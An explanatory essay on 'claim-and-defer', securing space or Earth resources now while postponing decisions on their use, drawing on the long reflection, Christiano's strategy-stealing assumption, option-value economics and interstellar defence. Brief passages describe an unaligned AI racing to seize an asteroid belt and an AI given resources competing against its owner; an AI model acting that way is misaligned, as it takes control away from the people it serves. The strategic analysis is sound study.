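# Claiming Resources Now While Deferring Decisions on Their Use

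## What it means to claim first and decide later

Claim-and-defer is a strategy for anyone who could gain control of a large new resource before knowing what it should be used for. The claimant secures the resource now and leaves its final use to be decided later. Most discussion of it comes from writers on the long-term future, who have asteroids, stars and galaxies in mind, but a government could do the same with farmland or a copper deposit.

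Suppose two powers, Alice and Bob, can both reach an asteroid belt that nobody owns. Each name stands for a whole country or company, including its leaders, members and machines. Neither power knows how the belt should be used. Some of Alice's citizens want to fill it with habitats, others want to turn it into computers that run digital minds, a few would leave the asteroids as they are, and most haven't thought about it much. Bob's citizens are just as undecided.

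A wrong answer could do more harm than leaving the belt empty. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of thinking hard before settling space, illustrates this with two theories of what makes a population good. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level views subtract a threshold from each life's welfare before adding up the results. If the threshold is 2 and Alice fills the belt with a billion minds whose lives have a welfare of 1 each, she adds a billion units of value according to totalism but removes a billion according to the critical-level view. Alice therefore has a reason to want more time to decide, though whether she gets it depends partly on Bob.

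### Three orders of action

The two powers could pause before deciding, agreeing that neither will touch the belt until they have worked out what to do with it. Each would then have to trust, or check, that the other is keeping the agreement. The agreement may also have to cover much more than the belt, since whoever builds the bigger industry at home during the pause will be ahead when it ends. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a survey of the field by a careers-advice organisation, warns that serious delays in space can require more agreement between countries than is realistic. Companies see a growing market there, and governments worry about reconnaissance and a rival's dominance.

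Alice could also decide first and then claim, without any deal. She keeps her ships at home until her philosophers report. She loses nothing if Bob happens to wait too, but otherwise he may own the belt by the time she reaches a conclusion. She therefore faces first-mover pressure, the incentive to act early because latecomers get less or nothing.

Alice could instead claim resources first and decide how to use them later. She sends machines to secure all or part of the belt, uses up as little of it as she can, and then considers what to do with it. Bob can do the same with whatever she has not taken. Claims can also be legal, which requires no machines at first. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reprints an interview in which the philosopher Will MacAskill imagined giving each of ten billion living people a ten-billionth of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each,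 and letting them trade. People could own galaxies before knowing what to do with them. MacAskill was unsure whether anyone could enforce such a division far into the future. He also doubted that it was the best process, because if there is a correct answer about what to do with galaxies, many of the owners might miss it.

Claim-and-defer tries to secure resources without spending them yet. It is easy to confuse with expanding and thinking at the same time. A reader who replied to *For A Deep Reflection* favoured something like the latter, with moral reflection running alongside expansion and not delaying it much. Under that plan, Alice's settlers start building on the asteroids while the debate goes on, and the use of each asteroid they build on is no longer open to debate.

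### Exclusion, holding and an open decision

The strategy has three parts: an act that excludes others, a period of holding, and a later decision whose outcome is not settled in advance. A case can lack any of these and still look like claim-and-defer from the outside.

A claim here is any legal or physical act that keeps others from using a resource without the claimant's consent. Alice could claim the asteroid belt by patrolling it with armed spacecraft, or by holding a title deed, provided Bob respects the court that enforces it. If she only plants a flag and Bob mines around it, she has not claimed the belt, and her later decision about how to use it will probably have little effect on what he does.

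A claimant can lose a resource to someone else or use it up before deciding what to do with it. Bob may seize the asteroid belt in year 80 of a debate that runs to year 300. Or Alice may exhaust the belt's ice herself, because her guard ships use it for propellant and may be guarding it for centuries. Some consumption seems unavoidable, since guarding a resource takes resources. What matters in practice is how much is left, and in what condition, at the time of the decision.

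The hardest part to check is whether the decision is still open. Suppose Alice's machines spend the waiting period building habitats, because her engineers knew how to design them. When the debate ends, she can in principle still choose computers or wilderness, but only by demolishing homes, perhaps with people in them. Or suppose the machines build nothing, and she hands the decision to a council whose members have all sworn to vote for habitats. Either way, she has colonised the belt after a delay. One way to test this is to ask whether the belt would have gone to a different use if the deliberation had come out differently. If it would not have for any serious alternative, Alice did not defer the decision.

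Most real cases would fall somewhere in between, with different degrees of entrenchment, which is how much making or holding a claim fixes the resource's final use or makes some uses harder to choose. When entrenchment is low, Alice has in the meantime something close to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls flexible influence, meaning power and resources that she can later use for whatever goal she settles on.

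### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord described a well-known model for the deliberation that Alice postpones. His strategy for humanity has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of permanently ruining its future is low and stays low. It then enters the long reflection, a period for working out what sort of future would be best. Finally, it begins building the future it chose.

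In the key passages reproduced in the blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord gives the ultimate aim as "a final answer to the question of which is the best kind of future". If moral questions have no true answers, the aim becomes whatever people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they would never converge, it becomes the best conciliation between the remaining views, and an endnote considers a deal in which rival worldviews divide up the galaxies. In a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he explained the order of these steps by comparing it to dealing with a fire, where you put out the flames, fit alarms and sprinklers, and then work out how to use your resources well. He argued for deciding before acting because people may be unable to revise what they have done with the universe.

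Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. Ord guessed centuries or more. The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill, who used the phrase in interviews before Ord's book came out, once mentioned a million. MichaelA quotes the last two estimates. By contrast, *For A Deep Reflection* expects that AI systems could at some point drive more progress in a few years of reflection than unaided humans could in a thousand. The length matters a great deal to Alice, because holding a belt for a million years is a very different project from holding it for three.

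If Alice had no rival, she would lose little by thinking for even as long as the longest estimates suggest. Galaxies are receding beyond humanity's reach as the universe expands, but in *The Precipice* Ord puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year, and he rejects a "grand strategy of haste" on that ground. Ten thousand years of thinking would forfeit about two parts in a million, and a million years about one part in five thousand. The threat comes from other people. When 80,000 Hours asked Ord what might stop humanity from reflecting and then acting on the result, he accepted both of the interviewer's suggestions, competition and intractable disagreement. He took some comfort that hardly anyone is fighting over the ideal future at present, but he thought the fight might start once people realise that they could bring their visions about, which is roughly when Alice and Bob can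 reach the belt.

Critics doubt that the long reflection could begin or last. Stocker raises both questions in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*. The economist Robin Hanson takes them up in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, where he describes the proposal as stopping irreversible change while everyone talks for a very long time. Someone would presumably have to enforce this, yet supporters of the proposal, in a passage Hanson quotes, hope to need only the "bare minimum of internationally binding constraints". *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives another objection from Stocker and Hanson, that reaching existential security would itself require large irreversible decisions, including some about settling space, which the reflection was supposed to inform.

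Claim-and-defer offers a way to reflect without first getting Bob to wait, but it may conflict with the long reflection as others have described it. In MacAskill's version, as MichaelA quotes it, humanity does more or less nothing about moving to the stars until the reflection is over, with "as little locked in as possible". The Global Priorities Institute's agenda gives the attempt to spread to the stars as an example of something the reflection should precede. Alice's machines would already be out there, so whether she is protecting the long reflection or breaching it depends on whether a claim is itself one of the irreversible steps.

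### Lock-in, defence dominance and self-replicating probes

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can any longer change some feature of the future in practice. The feature might be good, such as a permanent end to slavery, but writers who worry about lock-in mostly have bad ones in mind. In *The Precipice*, Ord describes existential catastrophe as getting stuck with a bad set of futures, including a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and a dystopia with no way out. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, he said that a civilisation that follows a poor path for millions of years, but could have turned back at any time, would be a failure but not a catastrophe in his sense. Alice could fail in either way, by losing the ability to repurpose the belt or by keeping that ability and never using it.

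Defence dominance means that holding a resource takes much less effort than seizing it. If Bob needs ten units of effort to overcome each unit Alice puts into defence, he can have five times her resources and still fail to evict her, even when both commit everything they have. The order of arrival then matters enormously. If attacking takes less effort than defending, arriving early matters much less, because the stronger party can take the belt whenever it likes. Nobody has fought a war over an asteroid or a star, and 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that the openness of space would favour offence.

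A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds and sends them onward. 80,000 Hours compares it to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns. No such probe exists. To settle another star, a probe would have to get through four stages that Ord lists as hard in *The Precipice*: acceleration, surviving the voyage, deceleration, and building a base at the far end. If every probe makes one copy per round, the number doubles each time, and after 37 rounds a single launch has become more than a hundred billion probes, about one for every star in the Milky Way by MacAskill's rough count. Travel times would stretch those rounds over a very long period, but the senders might finish their part in an afternoon. This is why 80,000 Hours thinks a burst of launches could settle most of the places anyone will ever settle, and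 could be hard to reverse.

### Claims in space and claims on Earth

The belt is a convenient example because nobody lives there or uses it. On Earth, however, land, minerals and energy sites nearly all lie inside some state's territory, usually with an owner and often with neighbours, so a claimant has to buy, lease, legislate or conquer. Keeping a valley idle for two centuries while deciding how to use it also deprives people who could have farmed it. But mistakes are easier to fix on Earth. A parliament can tax or expropriate a landowner next year, whereas an order to a probe around another star takes years to arrive even at the speed of light.

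Resources also differ in how well they keep. Copper in the ground will still be there in ten thousand years. A dam or a solar site produces a flow of energy, which is lost if nobody stores or uses it that day. Computing capacity is even harder to keep, because chips wear out and become outdated within years. Holding it for a century means replacing the hardware repeatedly, which takes factories, electricity and income. It is hard to see how anyone could earn that income without putting the machines to work for others in the meantime.

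The law in space also differs from the law on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, bars countries from appropriating celestial bodies, and 80,000 Hours describes the international rules as sparse and out of date. Some countries have started filling the gaps with their own laws. In 2015 the United States provided for its citizens and companies to hold property rights in space resources, and the United Arab Emirates passed its own law in 2023. Claims on Earth and claims in space are still connected, because whoever controls the energy, factories and computers on Earth is likely to be the one who can launch.

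For all of these resources, the question is whether claiming them changes the later choice of values. We can compare Alice at the end of her debate with a second Alice who had the same debate while the belt lay safe and untouched. We can then ask whether both have the same uses open to them at the same relative cost, and whether the same sort of people would be choosing and would want the same things. The first Alice may have meant to be value-neutral, favouring no set of final aims over another, but a strategy can be neutral in its aim without being neutral in its justification or its effect.

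## The argument for claiming first

Alice would have little reason to claim the belt early if she could count on her rivals to wait, but some of them might see no point in waiting. An unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people around it, might already know that it wants to turn the asteroids into as many copies of some machine as possible. It could start tomorrow, while Alice's citizens are still arguing about habitats. If knowing what you want gives you a lasting head start, careful people will tend to lose control of the future to anything with simple, fixed aims.

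In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. The people would need their own aligned AI, meaning one that tries to do what they want.

The assumption is somewhat appealing because very different plans can begin the same way. The unaligned AI needs ships, energy, factories and some means of defence before it can fill the belt with its machines. Alice needs all of these if she chooses habitats or computers, and at least the ships and defences if she chooses wilderness. Her AI can therefore copy the rival's first steps while leaving the belt's final use undecided.

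In the comments under his post, Christiano gave an example of the instruction he had in mind: "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Money and a supply of energy are fairly flexible, but a half-built factory that can make only one machine is not. The person giving the instruction may be unable to tell which resources will help her in the long run, so her AI would have to judge that for her, and do so as well as the unaligned AI does.

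### A proof borrowed from board games

The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a cross anywhere, then follow that strategy as though she had moved second. If the strategy ever called for the square she had already filled, she would put a cross in any free square instead. An extra cross never hurts in this game, so she would win. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

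The proof works only if both players have the same moves with the same results, and if an extra move is never a disadvantage. In chess, a player can reach a position where she would rather not move. In Go, White usually gets bonus points for moving second, so the same moves don't have the same results for both players.

The strategy to be stolen in this proof turns out not to exist. The proof also assumes two players who take turns, but powers competing for an asteroid belt don't take turns, and there may be more than two of them. Christiano relied on a different result, which Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her game, each of n players chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1 (hence "unit-sum"). The shares may also depend on some fact about the world that the players don't know. The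 game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares.

A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random. Taylor proved that if a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows how everyone else is choosing, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

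Suppose Alice controls 75 of 100 players and an unaligned AI controls the other 25, so k is 4. Alice divides her players into three groups of 25, and each group independently chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the AI. All four groups are now the same size and play the same way, so by symmetry each expects a quarter of the prize, and Alice expects three quarters. She doesn't need to understand why the AI's strategy works. If it exploits something about the world that she has never noticed, her groups exploit it equally well. She also doesn't need to coordinate all 75 players, since each group only has to be as well organised as the AI's 25.

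A smaller coalition has no such guarantee. Taylor imagined a game in which every player names a number, for example from 1 to 1,000, and those who pick the most popular one split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will take nearly all of the prize, because an outsider has a one in a thousand chance of guessing it. Even a majority's guaranteed share rises in steps as the majority grows. A commenter pointed out that in some games a coalition with just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize.

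Taylor noted that, in the case of asteroids, what an agent should do to gain resources depends on where it is, so copying another agent's movements exactly would often be useless. Alice has to copy something more general, such as how the rival turns its surroundings into ships, and Taylor thought it was not obvious how to do that.

Alice also fails to copy her rival's strategy if the rival launches this year and she sends identical ships in three centuries. Under defence dominance, she may find the belt full of entrenched machines. The strategy-stealing argument therefore supports launching when her rival does rather than waiting. She can postpone only those parts of the plan that depend on what she wants.

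Even if Alice can match the rival's share, she may not get what she would have wanted. Wei Dai, who has debated these questions with Christiano for years, made this point in the comments on the 2019 post. He thought people were using the phrase for two different claims. One is that a group can capture its proportion of flexible influence. The other adds that the universe and our values are such that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. If some of Alice's citizens conclude that nobody should ever have touched the belt, holding three quarters of it will not give them what they wanted, however flexible her control is.

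Dai had first questioned the word "assumption". He thought the idea worked better as a goal, since people would have to make it true. Christiano answered that he meant something one might assume for the sake of argument, which led Dai to separate the two claims. Christiano's post lists many ways the assumption could be false of real AI systems.

### Competing and thinking separately

In 2021 Christiano used the idea in a proposal to decouple deliberation from competition. Deliberation meant working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition included making money, racing to build infrastructure, campaigning for office and fighting wars. He worried that competition would distort deliberation, and wanted to arrange things so that people would reach the same conclusions regardless of how the competition was going.

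Pausing is a special case of this. If Alice and Bob both stop competing until they have made up their minds, the competition can't affect their conclusions. But Christiano thought this would be difficult, since they would have to halt economic development as well as fighting. He considered a pause possible, but uncertain and distant enough that people would probably want a stopgap. Decoupling could serve as one because it lets the competition go on, so Alice can begin without Bob's consent.

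People can already claim resources first and decide how to use them later, to a limited extent. Alice could compete for forty years and start deliberating once the competition is over, or leave the deliberation to her grandchildren. But forty years of competing would change her, and her grandchildren would grow up in whatever society the competition had produced.

Christiano expected aligned AI to make it much easier to separate claiming resources from deciding how to use them. Alice's AI systems would earn money for her, fight if necessary and keep her safe, while Bob's did the same for him. Eventually Alice and Bob would contribute so little to the contest that they could stop thinking about it. Once they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AI systems how to use the resources. This depends on the systems being loyal, and capable enough to protect their owners from the effects of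 the contest. If Alice's AI isn't aligned, every resource she gives it for the contest strengthens a system that may end up competing with her.

Claiming resources could go much faster than deciding how to use them. Christiano thought explosive economic growth might come within 50 to 100 years, or much sooner, and bring technology close to its limits. But he wanted the people deliberating to change slowly and carefully, by talking, refining their norms and raising new generations. Alice's machines might finish dividing the belt with Bob's before her citizens had agreed on how to run the debate.

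Claim-and-defer applies decoupling to resources that nobody yet holds. Decoupling protects Alice's thinking from what happens in the belt, but claim-and-defer also requires her to protect the belt from her machines while she thinks.

Christiano recognised that decoupling has drawbacks even when it works. If Alice's share doesn't depend on how well she deliberates, she keeps it even if she never thinks about how to use it. Bob's citizens could reason badly, reach absurd conclusions, and still have half the belt to use on them. Ordinarily, more careful competitors would gradually take over from such people. Christiano found it scary to lose that check, though on balance he still favoured decoupling.

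He also expected any version of decoupling to benefit some people at others' expense. Someone who simply wants things from Earth to spread across the universe may do better if competition is left to shape everyone's values, so she could lose from decoupling even if its designers meant it to be neutral between values.

### The value of deciding later

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, in connection with forests and dams. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. A planner can't easily undo the road, and doesn't yet know how much people will value the forests in future. Henry showed that a planner who replaces the uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if she doesn't mind risk. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached a similar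 conclusion in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974).

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument with a tract of land and two periods. The owner can develop the land now, and it will then stay developed. She can also leave it alone for the first period, learn what each use would be worth, and choose at the start of the second. The value of keeping the choice open is

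E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]),

where D and P are the second-period values of developed and preserved land, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what she can expect if she learns first and then picks the better use. The second is what she can expect if she picks the use that looks better on average today.

Suppose an owner's land will be worth either 100 as farmland and 20 as forest, or 20 as farmland and 100 as forest, with equal chances. Each use is worth 60 on average, so choosing today gives her 60. Choosing once she knows which use is worth more gives her 100, so the option to wait is worth 40. The option is never worth less than zero, because an owner who waits can still do whatever she would have done at the start. But she loses the harvests the farm would have produced in the meantime, and if they are worth more than 40, she should plough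 the land now.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, points out that the argument depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning more. If Alice has no prospect of learning more, she has no reason to defer. If her debate about the belt will make no progress in three hundred years, an open choice at the end is worth no more than one today. The argument also applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices. When an owner can develop a little at a time, uncertainty doesn't always favour holding back.

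Fisher showed that the same mathematics applies to a firm deciding when to build a factory, and that both cases resemble a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. A claim on the belt works in roughly the same way, because Alice gives up something now for the right to choose later. That right is worth more the less she knows today and the more she expects to learn.

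### How rivals erode the value of waiting

All of this applies to an owner who will still have her land next year. Alice doesn't own the belt, so Bob can take it while she waits.

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. The cost of adopting falls over time, so each firm would like to wait. But whichever adopts first makes the technology less profitable for the other and may delay the other's adoption. Each firm therefore has a reason to move just before its rival. In their model, the threat of pre-emption brings the first adoption forward until the firm that adopts first does no better than the second.

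They also found that this doesn't hold in general for more than two firms, and that two firms may both still adopt late if the gain from adopting first is small enough. Similarly, Alice and Bob might both wait without a treaty if arriving first brought little advantage, for example because the belt was easy to seize from its holder.

Competition can eliminate nearly all the value of waiting. A firm with no rivals for an opportunity will normally wait to invest until it expects a large gain. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, found that competing firms invest when they expect to do little better than break even.

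In *Networks, Options and Preemption*, Mason and Weeds (2000) imagined two shopkeepers choosing sites on a street where future demand is uncertain. The first to arrive can take the middle of the street. Her rival has to take one end, and waits to open until there are more customers. If both are free to go first, the leader opens as soon as leading is no worse than following, which is earlier than the two would have chosen if they had planned together.

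A shopkeeper who opens in the middle of the street claims the site and decides its use at the same time. Mason and Weeds also discussed internet addresses, which people can claim before deciding how to use them. Registering an address was free until about 1994, and in 1999 it cost only 70 dollars for the first two years. Someone sold business.com for 150,000 dollars in 1997. A person who registered a name like that kept everyone else from using it and could take years to decide what to put there.

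Claim-and-defer tries to separate claiming asteroids and stars from deciding how to use them. If Alice can exclude Bob without building anything, then she alone holds the option to use them later, as a landowner does. But while a registry enforces the ownership of internet addresses, Alice may have to guard the asteroid belt herself. Claim-and-defer also relieves only the pressure to decide early, not the pressure to claim early, because Bob can still race her to make the claim.

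### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Alice sees two possible uses for the belt, habitats and computers. One is worth 100 and the other 20, but she has no idea which is which, so the expected value of deciding now is 60. After deliberating, she would pick the better use nine times out of ten, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92. Claiming the belt costs 5.

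If Alice waits until she has finished deliberating, the belt will still be free with probability q, so waiting is worth 92q. If she claims the belt and decides at once, she gets 60 − 5 = 55.

If she claims and defers, there is some chance, e, that the claim itself fixes the use. Perhaps the machines that hold the belt can't do so without converting it into something. If F is what the belt is worth in that case, claim-and-defer is worth

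92(1 − e) + Fe − 5.

This makes e a crude measure of entrenchment. The table gives the value of claim-and-defer for two values of F.

| Chance that the claim fixes the use (e) | Value if F = 60 | Value if F = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 | 87 |
| 0.25 | 79 | 71.5 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 56 |
| 0.75 | 63 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 55 | 25 |

When F is 60, a claim that fixes the use does no worse than Alice's best guess today. Deferring is then never worse than deciding at once, and is better whenever the choice might stay open. This is the most favourable case for the strategy, and it is easy to assume without noticing.

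But nobody chose the fixed use on its merits. Alice's engineers might choose machines that are easy to defend, and those machines might shape the belt in ways that suit their own operation. If the resulting use is worth only 30, deferring beats deciding at once only if e is below about 0.52. Above that, Alice does better to choose hastily than to defer and risk her equipment locking in a worse use.

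The comparison with waiting depends mostly on q. If F is 30 and the belt has a 40 per cent chance of staying free, waiting is worth 36.8, and claim-and-defer is better than waiting as long as e is below about 0.81. But when e is between 0.52 and 0.81, deciding at once is better than either. If the belt has a 90 per cent chance of staying free, waiting is worth 82.8, and claim-and-defer is better than waiting only if e is below about 0.07. Even with F at 60, e would have to be below about 0.13. If q is above about 0.95, Alice should wait even if her claim is certain to leave every use open, because the cost of claiming is greater than the value it protects.

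Someone can therefore accept a lot of entrenchment if they think rivals are about to take the belt, but almost none if they think it will probably stay free. Two people who disagree about the rivals could disagree about whether to send Alice's machines, even if they agree about everything the machines would do to the asteroids.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes the belt is worth nothing to Alice if Bob takes it, but its value to her depends on how he would use it. If he would use it well enough for her to value the result at 40, waiting with q at 0.4 is worth 60.8 instead of 36.8, which is better than deciding at once. If he would fill it with suffering minds, its value to her would be negative, and she would have more reason to hurry.

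It also assumes that a claim, once made, holds until the deliberation ends, and that Alice pays for it only once. In practice she might pay for guards every year and lose the belt anyway. The example favors waiting in one respect, since Alice then gets the belt free if nobody else has taken it, although she would have to secure it eventually. It also assumes that she deliberates equally well whether or not she is competing with Bob in the meantime.

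The value of q also depends on what Alice does. If Bob sees her building a fleet, he may stop waiting too, whatever she says about keeping her options open. A careful power that claims early because it expects others to do so can help cause the race it feared.

The argument's largest omission is the cost of everyone trying to claim first. Suppose that claiming gets cheaper as ships improve, so that a claim costing 5 in 2150 would have cost 90 in 2060. Alice and Bob would both like to go in 2150. But if Alice plans to, Bob can go in 2149 and take the whole belt, so she has to plan for 2148. By Fudenberg and Tirole's reasoning, they keep moving their dates earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. If the belt is worth 92 to the winner and the loser gets nothing, one of them claims it shortly before 2060, when a claim costs about 92. The winner can still decide how to use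 the belt, but claiming it cost about as much as it is worth.

Rivals can also waste resources by trying harder at the same time. Wei Dai gave a small model of this in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it has, and wins a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total effort. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

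(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

If both burned next to nothing, they would split the new galaxy and finish with almost 1 each. But that outcome isn't stable. If B burns only 0.01, A can burn 0.09 and win nine tenths of the galaxy. The only stable outcome is for both to burn 0.25, half of what they started with, because then neither can gain by changing how much it burns. They still split the new galaxy evenly, and each finishes with 0.75.

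Copying doesn't help here. Each player matches the other perfectly and gets an equal share, as we would expect from the strategy-stealing argument, but together they have destroyed a quarter of the total. Taylor's theorem is about shares that add up to 1 and doesn't cover the size of the prize being shared.

Dai took the worry from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, and thought that settling space would be closer to a tragedy of the commons than a unit-sum game. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, disagreed in the same discussion. His understanding was that a very small fraction of one's resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more resources wouldn't win a larger share. He wasn't very confident, and said he hadn't looked into it seriously. Another participant argued that beyond some point, getting closer to the speed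 of light gives no meaningful advantage. Dai agreed about speed, but thought a player could still gain by sending more colony ships, escorted by warships.

They disagree about whether extra effort keeps winning extra territory. If it soon stops doing so, the figure of 5 in the worked example may be about right even when both powers claim. If it doesn't, the right figure depends on what Bob spends. In a contest like Dai's over a belt worth 92, Alice and Bob would each spend 23 and expect to win half the belt, worth 46, for a net gain of 23 each. Alice would still be right to compete, since she gets nothing if Bob competes and she doesn't. But they could each have had 46 by agreeing in advance to divide the belt. Bob would give up less under such a deal than under a pause, because he could go on building at home, but Alice would still need a way to hold him to it.

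## When waiting forfeits the resource

In the worked example, whether Alice should wait depended mostly on q, the chance that the asteroid belt would still be unclaimed when her debate ended. Someone who waits can lose a resource to natural processes or to rivals. Natural losses are slow and affect everyone alike, while a rival may take the whole belt in a year and keep it.

### What nature takes

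In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that delaying space settlement loses an enormous amount to nature. Stars shine whether or not anyone uses the light, so energy is lost every year without settlement. Bostrom assumed about ten trillion stars in our local supercluster of galaxies, each powering a huge computer that runs human-like minds. On those assumptions, each second of delay forfeits about 10²⁹ potential lives. If each star instead supported ten billion biological people, the loss would be about 10¹⁴ potential lives per second.

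Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support. He estimated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which implies that each year of delay loses less than a billionth of the total. In a comment on his decoupling proposal, Christiano put the loss at roughly a billionth of the value per year, but did not derive the figure.

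The yearly loss of about one part in five billion that Ord gave in *The Precipice* follows from his paper *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, a signal that leaves today at the speed of light can only ever reach places now within about 16.5 billion light years. On a map that stretches along with the universe, this limit moves inward by one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside the limit, and three or four of them become unreachable each year.

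Stars like the Sun also burn about one ten-billionth of their fuel each year, since they last about ten billion years. Including the loss from expansion, the total yearly loss is still less than a billionth.

Bostrom pointed out that the answer changes for someone who counts only the welfare of people who already exist. That person should care about more than the fraction, because if settlement comes a century late, nearly all of those people will have died before they could benefit.

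### Overtaken on the way

A rival gives Alice a reason to hurry only if leaving early would let her reach the resource first and keep it. She will not reach it first if a faster craft leaves later and overtakes hers.

Andrew Kennedy analysed the first problem in *Interstellar Travel: The Wait Calculation and the Incentive Trap of Progress* (2006). If ships keep getting faster, travellers who set out today may find that people who left later have already settled the destination. This gives them, and everyone after them, a reason to wait. Kennedy showed that the waiting should end at some point, because one departure date gives the earliest arrival.

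Suppose a voyage would take T years if it began today, and that speeds grow at a steady rate g. A ship that leaves after t years arrives after

t + T·e^(−gt)

years. This is smallest when the remaining voyage takes 1/g years. The table shows a voyage that would take 10,000 years today, with speeds growing by about 1 per cent a year (both numbers are invented).

| Departure (years from now) | Length of voyage (years) | Arrival (years from now) |
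|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 1,353 | 1,553 |
| 460 | 101 | 561 |
| 600 | 25 | 625 |

Alice should leave in about year 460. If she leaves in year 200, Bob can leave more than two centuries later and arrive almost a thousand years before her. If she waits until year 600, nobody will overtake her, but anyone who left in year 460 will arrive before her.

The speed of light eventually ends this growth. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how fast self-replicating probes could travel between galaxies. A launcher at home can supply the initial push, but the probe has to carry the fuel to stop. They assumed a payload of 30 grams, which would build everything else on arrival. A probe that brakes with nuclear fission would weigh 35 tonnes at launch and could travel at 50 per cent of the speed of light. With fusion, a 15-tonne probe could travel at 80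 per cent, and with antimatter, a 5-kilogram probe could travel at 99 per cent.

Extra resources can't easily substitute for better probe technology. By one calculation, a fission probe able to stop from 99 per cent of light speed would need a launch mass of 2.9 × 10²⁷ kilograms, more than the mass of Jupiter.

If Alice sends a fission probe to a star 100 light years away, it arrives after 200 years. Bob's antimatter probe needs only 101 years, so he can launch it almost 99 years after hers and still arrive first. If the target is 100,000 light years away, he has almost 99,000 years in which to launch. A head start is therefore least useful for the most distant resources, unless the first ships are already close to the speed limit. In his comment, Christiano similarly expected nobody to leave the solar system until the technology was extremely mature, because anyone who left earlier would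 easily be overtaken.

Speed also matters more than promptness for the total volume Alice can reach. If we ignore how the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe, the distance it can cover is proportional to its speed. Travelling at 51 rather than 50 per cent of light speed would give her about 6 per cent more volume. She would have to delay for over 300 million years to lose that much to expansion.

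Once both sides have craft that travel at nearly the speed of light, however, even a small head start is hard to overcome. If Alice launches an antimatter probe at the star 100 light years away, nothing Bob launches more than about a year later can get there first. The pressure to launch at the stars may therefore be weak for a long time and then become intense quite suddenly.

### Holding on against an attacker

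Jordan Stone, a writer on space governance, has tried to estimate how much interstellar war favours the defender. He imagined two civilisations, each with a Dyson swarm, a vast collection of solar collectors orbiting a star. If one used its entire swarm to attack, he thought the other could defend itself with about a fifth of its own, and perhaps as little as a twentieth.

His argument relies heavily on distance. An attacker 100 light years away sees the defender as it was a century ago. It has to guess what defences will exist when its weapons arrive, and then wait another century to see whether the attack worked. Meanwhile, the defender can repair the damage with material and energy from its own star. It can also surround the star with debris, which would absorb the first shots and give some warning of the rest. Even an attacker that destroyed the swarm would have to occupy the system,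 since surviving ships could return and rebuild.

Stone presented the ratio as his opinion, and he thought the balance would be quite different for new arrivals. A first mover might reach a star only a few years before the second, and still have no debris field or swarm when the second arrives. He guessed that building a primitive swarm would take about 20 years, and that battles between spacecraft in that period would strongly favour the attacker. He also thought that killing a system's human inhabitants, for example with radiation, would be much easier than taking its energy from machines.

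Even at five to one, Bob can win if he brings the resources of six stars against Alice's one. The argument from distance hardly applies to the asteroid belt. Light crosses the inner solar system in minutes, so Bob can watch his weapons land and adjust his aim.

80,000 Hours thought that space might favour offence. Christiano thought this was perhaps the most likely reason people would need to settle everything before expanding. If resources are as easy to seize as to defend, people would still need an agreement after making early claims, and those claims could start wars that an agreement would have prevented.

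### A race for sunlight

Stone expects the decisive race in space to take place around the Sun. He built on Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. The first collectors would send power to mining machines on the planet, which would launch material for more collectors, which would power more mining. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post critical of the plan, puts the plan's duration at about 31 years. According to Stone, 99 per cent of the material would be launched in the last four years.

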